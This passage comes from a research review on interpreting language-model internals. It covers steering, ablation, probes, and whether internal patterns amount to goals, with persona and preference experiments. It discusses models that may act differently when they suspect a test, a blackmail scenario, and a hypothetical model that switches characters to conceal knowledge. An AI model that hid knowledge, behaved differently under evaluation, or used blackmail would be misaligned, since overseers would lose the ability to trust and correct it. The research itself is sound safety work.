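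A change made at one layer can also fade in later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering one layer shifted the probe's reading there, but the shift disappeared a few layers later. Steering a range of layers carried the change through to the output. Something similar may explain why patching single layers never changed which move the language model made on a text grid. Other token positions may already have held copies of the original information, or later layers may have restored it.

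Probe accuracy is sometimes a good guide to where to intervene. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) found that, in the models it tested, the layers where a probe best distinguished productive from unproductive reasoning were also the best layers for intervention. The safest check is to try both probing and steering at each layer, using randomly assigned labels as a control for the probe and a random vector as a control for steering. If a probe can learn random labels nearly as well as real ones, its accuracy reveals little about the model.

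### Compensation after ablation

In *self-repair*, also called the Hydra effect, other components compensate for one that has been removed. This could be one reason why Nadaf only partly reduced misalignment by removing the character directions after harmful fine-tuning.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that some components oppose a signal all the time, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition. This is a simpler mechanism than a backup that switches on when the main component fails.

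They studied how four chat models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how much each later component contributed:

contribution = own + γλ

The number λ is 1 in the normal model, −1 when the neuron has the value it would have for the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The component then contributes −2 in the normal model, which opposes the correct verdict, and +1 when λ is 0, which supports it. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who measured only these two points might think it had switched on to preserve the correct verdict.

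Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights like the one in the example. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components associated with words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may differ among other components.

Some backup components may be inactive until the main components are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring components individually in an intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component. Its method removes the main components first, then looks for others whose removal now has a larger effect. This recovered the known backups in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, and the study extended the method to eight other models.

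Compensation also depends on what was removed, not just on the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) showed this in a vision model by comparing ablations with equally large changes unrelated to what the removed block had computed.

Ablation can overshoot too. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 for a true statement and 8 for its false counterpart. The false value is 1 away from the midpoint of 9, but setting the neuron to zero puts it 9 away. Removing the 28 directions in the blackmail test may also have overshot, leaving a weaker signal for "fake" or "fictional" than any ordinary email would produce. Replacing those components with their values from a scene the model treats as real would be a less disruptive test.

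### Effects from associated concepts

A vector named after one concept may have its effect through another that often occurs with it. In the emotion study, a probe trained on speech was 56 per cent accurate at identifying which of five emotions a text expressed, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Removing two broad dimensions, how pleasant and how energetic an emotion is, reduced accuracy to 18 per cent. A "joy" vector may therefore mostly make text more pleasant and energetic.

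Comparing the vector with random vectors can't rule out that a related concept causes the effect. The vector needs to be compared with vectors for related concepts, such as excitement in this case. Suppressing "fake" in Claude raises the same problem. Testing the altered model on other tasks can also expose unintended changes, such as the effect on refusals that Tang and colleagues found.

Vectors can also interfere with one another. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with vectors for 19 general traits, testing all 171 pairs. In some pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. This happened only between traits that the model didn't already express strongly. Adding two vectors at full strength could have contributed to these drops by pushing the activations out of their normal range.

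### How reliably steering works

Steering can raise the average score even when it lowers the score on many inputs. If it adds 2 points on 70 per cent of inputs and takes away 1 point on the other 30 per cent, the average still rises by 1.1 points. Braun cites 2024 work by Tan and colleagues that found this kind of variation, along with some behaviours that steering couldn't change.

Braun investigated why steering is more reliable in some cases than others, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when the difference vectors between individual positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) average to (3, 0), which represents neither well because its cosine similarity with each is only 0.6.

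Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples lay further apart along the vector, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no such relationship. The two studies used different behaviours and may not have measured separation in the same way, so it is too early to use separation as a general test of whether steering will work.

Results also depend on the model. Zeng and colleagues classified a trait as steerable if it scored below 70 out of 100 without steering and the strongest steering raised its score by at least 10 points. By that standard, 28 of their 53 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 18 in gpt-oss-20b. Most of the others were already strong without steering. These scores are averages, so steering may fail on particular prompts even for a steerable trait.

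### Why some cases have stronger evidence

The evidence is strongest for goals in small game-playing networks, where researchers know the target and, in Sokoban, have both traced and changed the plan. They have few of these advantages with language models. On the text grid, the patching was too broad to test the decoded map, and for the planted reward-model objective, researchers have read the related patterns but not changed them.

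In experiments on self-report, the right answer is unusually clear because the experimenter creates the state that the model has to report. But models may do well only on states that never occur in ordinary use. The evidence that they can name an injected concept is also weaker than the evidence that they can detect an injection.

The evidence on **personas** covers many traits and models, and some interventions have large effects that random features don't reproduce. But researchers usually build persona vectors from text and judge the results from text too. This makes it easier to show that a vector changes how a model writes, as Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector did, than to show that it represents a character.

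The main difficulty in studying **evaluation awareness** is labelling the prompts, because researchers know where a prompt came from but not whether the model took it for a test. Training models to reveal whether they think they are being tested gives better labels, but it may change what the models represent. The experiments on Claude measure more consequential behaviour, such as blackmail, and the steering tests include random features for comparison. These experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the altered patterns affect behaviour than that the patterns represent only the suspicion of being tested.

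## When an internal representation counts as a goal

A well-controlled experiment can show that a pattern affects behaviour without showing that the pattern is a goal, because beliefs, instructions and roles affect behaviour too. Still, it is tempting to move from one claim to the other with an argument like this:

1. A pattern inside the system encodes an outcome.
2. Changing the pattern changes how the system behaves towards that outcome.
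3. Any pattern that meets both conditions is a goal.
4. So the system has that goal.

Experiments can support the first two premises. The third is about what the word "goal" means, and it gives strange results for some familiar systems.

### A thermostat, a navigation app and an actor

A thermostat set to 20 degrees meets both conditions. Its setting encodes an outcome, and turning the dial to 22 makes it heat the room further. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) accepts that a thermostat has a goal in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind.

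But having a goal in that sense implies very little about what a system will do. If someone leaves a window open, the thermostat keeps the heat on and doesn't try another way to warm the room. People who worry about an AI system's goals usually want to know whether it would try other methods when one fails.

The thermostat's sensor reading also encodes a temperature, and changing it affects the room as reliably as turning the dial does. For example, cooling the sensor with an ice cube makes the heating come on. But the reading is more like a belief about the room than a goal.

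Unlike a thermostat, a navigation app plans a route and replans after a wrong turn. Changing either the destination or the map changes the route. If someone moves the airport ten kilometres on the app's map, the app will guide drivers to the wrong place, although the destination is still the airport. Similarly, when the maze network walked to a false location for the cheese, the experimenters may have changed where the network placed the cheese rather than what it was looking for. The app also has its destination only because a driver typed it in, and it would guide the driver anywhere else just as well.

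An actor playing a thief thinks about stealing a necklace, and this guides what he does, but only within the play. If the director changes the script, he steals a watch instead. After the show he leaves whatever he stole on the props table, and if a fire alarm rings, he forgets about it.

So premise 3 doesn't distinguish a system's goals from its beliefs, from other people's goals or from roles it is playing. A better version needs an account of what a goal is, and the main accounts disagree about whether to look inside the system.

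### Goals as useful predictions

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He calls this strategy the *intentional stance*. It is most useful for systems that are too complicated to predict from their physics or design. For example, we can guess a chess program's next move by assuming it wants to win, but we don't need to assume a thermostat wants anything because we can predict what it will do from its wiring.

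On this account, a system has a goal only if attributing the goal to it helps us predict what it does. It doesn't matter whether anyone finds a pattern that encodes the goal, and a pattern that changes behaviour isn't enough by itself.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. By their measure, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to maximise a particular utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. They use the example of a mouse that can move left or right, with cheese on one side:

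1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Imagine a range of model mice that seek the cheese with different degrees of reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. For each move, a model mouse's probability is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a larger β means a more reliable mouse.
3. Find the model mouse that best predicts the real one.
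4. Subtract the score for random guessing.

For a single decision, the formula is

goal-directedness = average of ln(probability of the actual move in the best model) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible moves)

If the real mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8. The first term is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Subtracting the value for random guessing, ln 0.5 or −0.69, gives the mouse a score of 0.19.

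| Moves towards the cheese | Goal-directedness towards the cheese |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

In the last row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, and they suggest adding a minus sign for anyone who wants to distinguish the two.

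This feature gives odd results when a system chooses between two targets. The maze network took the cheese over the corner in 71.4 per cent of the test mazes. If we treat each maze as one choice, the network scores about 0.09 for seeking the cheese and the same for seeking the corner. With the minus sign, the corner scores −0.09, as if the network were avoiding it, when in fact it was drawn to both and preferred the cheese. Measuring each attraction separately would require mazes that offer only one of the two targets.

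Doubling all the utilities doesn't change a system's score on the measure, and a system scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, from 0.69 for one two-way choice to 6.9 for ten, so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

The result also depends on which utility functions the researcher considers. If any utility function is allowed, every fixed habit is optimal for one that rewards exactly that habit. The measure is also based only on choices, so it can't distinguish the actor's theft from a real one while the play is running.

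### Goals as internal causes

Other accounts require the goal to be an internal state that causes the action. In belief-desire-intention theories, someone goes to the kitchen because they want coffee and believe it is there. Changing either state changes the action. If they learn that the coffee is in the office, they go there instead, and if they stop wanting coffee, its location no longer affects where they go.

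Chalmers points out that researchers who want to read such states from a network need to find an *attitude* as well as a content. An AI system might represent an earthquake because it believes that one has happened or because it has the goal of causing one. A list of active concepts isn't enough even to establish the content, since the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in "kill humans" and in "don't kill humans". The Jacobian lens, which lists single words, has the same limitation.

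Chalmers proposes a *thought log* as a long-term aim. In a chess game, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. No current method produces such a log reliably.

Two kinds of evidence could help researchers identify a system's goals: information, meaning what an internal pattern correlates with, and use, meaning what the pattern makes the system do. Probes rely on information. Researchers can train a probe to detect a belief-like state when they know the relevant facts, such as whether a board-game square holds a black piece. To train one to detect a goal, they would need examples already labelled with the system's goals, which are usually what they are trying to find out. Chalmers therefore says that probing doesn't obviously extend to goals.

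Steering and ablation provide evidence that a model uses a representation, but a trait can still be mistaken for a goal. Chalmers gives the example of a feature that is active when a model flatters the user. A person can be sycophantic without aiming to be, or even having the concept of sycophancy. The same problem applies to the persona vectors for sycophancy and evil, so a vector that makes a model more flattering is weak evidence that the model has flattery as a goal.

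Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from lasting dispositions. A network would encode the former in its activations and the latter in its weights. Many of the goals that matter most for safety would be dispositions. For example, the Sokoban network's tendency to pursue its targets may be encoded in its weights.

### The argument that goal-directedness isn't objective

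In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject both the behavioural and the internal approach as objective measures. Some of their objections concern unusual cases. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a determined search looks the same as random wandering. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues gives zero here, which is reasonable if we read it as "no evidence of this goal". The mouse may still want cheese, and a researcher can test this by putting some in the maze.

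Their strongest objection concerns *granularity*, or how finely we specify the goal. A mouse that always runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to have it. Adding a condition makes any of these descriptions more precise, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition. A probe has the same problem, because someone has to decide which examples count as having the goal.

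Other agents make behaviour harder to interpret too. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, so the second has to guess what the first is thinking, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the usual causal models assume a single agent, and that methods for several agents quickly require too much computation.

They raise two further problems with looking for goals inside the system. Different networks, or different parts of one network, may implement the same goal in different ways. A goal may also depend on things outside the network. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside the mouse represents cheese itself.

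A system might not represent its goal at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on real mice, whose brain cells tracked the animal's progress through a task and didn't need to encode a specific goal. The Sokoban network may not store its next target separately either. Premise 3 therefore also misses systems that pursue an outcome without having a separate pattern for it.

### Reading goals from the weights of 1,000 networks

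Rajcic and Søgaard tested their view by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for reliable statistics, both kinds of probe did no better than chance.

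Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes may have been unsuited to the problem. But they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly and can realise the same goal in many ways.

At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. A network can usually store the same solution in many equivalent arrangements of weights. Consider a toy network with one hidden unit and weights a and b, whose output for an input x is a × b × x. Suppose the first task requires the output to have the same sign as x, and the second requires the opposite sign.

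| Weights (a, b) | Output for x = 1 | Task solved |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | First |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | First |
| (1, −1) | −1 | Second |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | Second |

The average weights are (0, 0) for both tasks, so a contrast vector between them is zero. Yet we can tell which task any of the networks has learned by running it on a single test input. In larger networks, the hidden units can also appear in any order. Ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders, far more than a probe could learn from 1,000 examples. So the weights may completely determine the task even though a probe can't identify it from them.

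Most experiments on language models avoid this problem because they probe activations within one network. Every example comes from the same set of weights, so a direction found in one activation has the same role in the next. The failure to read tasks from separately trained networks doesn't predict that a probe will fail to find the location of the goal in one model's activations, and probes have found it.

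"Goal" also has a rather limited meaning in this experiment. The networks sorted points into groups and had no environment to act in, so they couldn't choose another way to reach a goal when the usual one failed.

But this reply supports only the claim that researchers can read information about goals. A probe that reads a target's location doesn't show what the system would do to reach it.

The reply is also weakest for goals that a network acquired in training. Researchers need examples with and without a goal to build a probe for it. If a network always has the goal, its activations only provide examples with the goal, so researchers have to compare different networks after all.

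Researchers can make this easier by comparing versions of a network that share a starting point, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning tends to leave most of a network's internal arrangement in place, so a direction in one version is likely to mean much the same in the other. This comparison works for a goal that someone adds later, but helps less with one that developed gradually during the original training.

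Whichever way researchers read the network, it remains unclear how specifically to describe its goal, though experiments can reduce the uncertainty. For example, moving the cheese away from the corner showed that the maze network was drawn to both. Replacing the cheese with a yellow block could test whether the color alone attracts it. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, as they do with people.

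I therefore accept only part of the conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measurement of goal-directedness depends on the candidate goals and the model of the agent that the researcher uses. But that doesn't make the result a matter of opinion. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who choose the same frame will agree about how fast a train is moving. Once researchers have fixed the candidates and the tests, they can find out which candidate best predicts what a system does in new situations.

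Rajcic and Søgaard still see some use in measurement. They want researchers to state their assumptions more openly, and they recommend observing how agents behave in realistic simulations, which doesn't require deciding in advance what the agents want.

### The network's goal or the persona's

Even clearly goal-directed behaviour doesn't show who has the goal. When an actor plays a thief who wants a necklace, the actor doesn't want it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies this distinction to chatbots. On their account, a language model simulates characters that can appear to have beliefs and goals, but has none itself.

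They add that a language model is more like an improviser than an actor with a script, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits. So it had never chosen one, unless it wrote its choice down somewhere.

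We could use the same test for goals. If a model appears to be working towards something halfway through a task, we can generate the rest many times from that point. If it heads for different outcomes each time, it probably hadn't committed to any of them.

Shanahan and colleagues focus on base models, but post-training might create goals that don't belong to any character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that reinforcement learning has produced excellent chess and Go players from random starting weights, without any human examples. Such a network can't have got its goal of winning from a character learned from human text.

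Their own persona selection model nevertheless holds that post-training mostly refines the Assistant, partly because reusing an existing character is a simple way to fit the training data. But they are unsure how complete the account is, and they describe several possibilities:

- The network is like an **operating system** that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. All the goals then belong to characters.
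- The network is an **alien agent** that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop playing it.
- The network contains a simple **router** that chooses which character should answer, and its choices serve an aim that no character has.

They illustrate the router with a hypothetical model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case the system conceals what it knows, but neither character is lying, so a probe for dishonest characters might find nothing.

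A coin-flip experiment provides some evidence that preferences can reach beyond the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, Claude will work out a dice probability, one of its favourite tasks, and if it lands tails, Claude will calculate how to poison a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and Claude has to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin was assigned to each, while the base model gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

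Claude was writing as the user, so this isn't simply the Assistant choosing a task, but it doesn't prove that the network has its own goals either. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or that the model may have learned to write stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. Training against harmful content could also make any text that leads to poisoning less likely. Repeating the experiment with harmless tasks that Claude dislikes, such as very dull ones, would test that last explanation.

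In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. A probe trained on the Assistant's choices also predicted the choices of other personas, and steering with the probe's direction changed those choices. This suggests that the personas compare options partly through the same mechanism. An earlier report on the project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, described the effect of steering as weak but statistically significant.

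This makes the choice between network and persona less stark. The mechanism that registers how attractive an option is could belong to the network and be shared by different personas, while the preferences that determine which options are attractive belong to the current persona.

Whether a goal belongs to the network or to a persona matters less for the immediate consequences than for prediction. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to email can affect the world whether it is acting for itself or playing a character who does. But a goal of the network itself should survive a change of persona, while a persona's goal should disappear. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant persona.

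### How stable language models' preferences are

A pursued goal should also persist through unrelated changes. Studies of language models' preferences give mixed evidence of this. The coin-flip result held across many pairs of tasks, and the probes from the preference study still predicted choices when a system prompt changed what the model preferred. Both results suggest that the choices don't depend only on how the prompt is worded.

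Other preferences are much less steady. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between a short-term and a long-term option at ten different time horizons. The researchers swapped the order of the options, changed their labels from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y", and placed the choice in eight different scenarios. At some horizons, most models almost always gave the same answer under different labels. At others, they were less consistent, and the order of the options also mattered more. Changing the scenario shifted some models' preference for the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected other models. The same scenario could make one family of models favour the long term more and another favour it less.

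Some of these changes are stronger evidence against a stable preference than others. Swapping the order of two options leaves the outcomes unchanged, so a model that changes its answer was responding partly to position. Changing the scenario, however, may give the model a good reason to choose differently. One of the eight scenarios emphasised long-term thinking, for example, so a model that became more patient may have been following that hint.

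*Alignment Revisited* (2025) examines another kind of change by comparing the principles a model states with the choices it makes in particular contexts. For one prompt, the researchers reworded a choice between two medical programmes that was originally about how many people each would save. Psychologists have long used problems like this to show that wording affects people's choices too. Sensitivity to wording makes a single question a poor way to find out what a model prefers, but it doesn't show that the model has no goals, since people have goals and are also sensitive to wording.

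The length of the answer could also matter. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values models express in short and long answers, and suggests linking the two during training to make them more consistent. It covers only models with up to 10 billion parameters, so its findings may not apply to larger ones.

Even stable preferences wouldn't settle whether a model has a goal, since a thermostat is more consistent than any of these models. A model that always picks the long-term option has shown what it chooses when offered a choice, but not that it would act to bring that outcome about.

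### Observations that would separate the two

Suppose an AI travel assistant keeps booking flights with one airline, and researchers find a direction in its activations that represents that airline. Steering along this direction makes the assistant book the airline more often. This result would count as evidence of a goal under the argument at the start of this section. The table lists further tests.

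| Test | If the model only represents the airline | If it pursues bookings with the airline |
|---|---|---|
| An email mentions the airline in passing | Activations look much as they do during booking | Part of the pattern appears only when the model chooses flights |
| The airline disappears from the usual booking site | The model books another airline | It looks for the airline's flights elsewhere |
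| The airline's flights become more expensive | It books a cheaper flight | It accepts some extra cost, and a similar amount from trip to trip |
| The list of flights appears in a different order | Its choice may follow the order | It still chooses the airline |
| The user already has a ticket with the airline | It may go on recommending the airline | It stops looking |
| Researchers remove the pattern | It forgets facts about the airline, or its bookings don't change | It stops favouring the airline but still knows where it flies |

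If the assistant fails to find the airline's flights elsewhere, it may have the goal but not know how to search for them. Everitt and colleagues, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard describe, account for this by first measuring what an agent can do and then checking how fully it uses those capabilities for the task.

The experiments on text grids are similar to the list of flights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports no statistically significant change in the agent's performance when researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. The agent was therefore following the target rather than a habit such as moving right, although the target still came from the prompt.

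Researchers also have to test the closest rival explanations of the assistant's choices. It might choose this airline because it prefers morning flights and the airline has most of them. Researchers could check this by offering morning flights with other airlines. If the assistant still chose this airline, they would then try to find out whether it prefers the company itself or something else about it, such as a simple booking page.

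Researchers could test whether the goal belongs to the Assistant persona or to the network by having the model book flights as several unrelated characters. If only the Assistant favours the airline, the goal belongs to that persona. If all the characters favour it, even those with good reasons to prefer another airline, the Assistant's habits may have carried over to them, or the goal may belong to the network. The preference should weaken as the characters become less like the Assistant if it carried over from that persona, but not if it belongs to the network.
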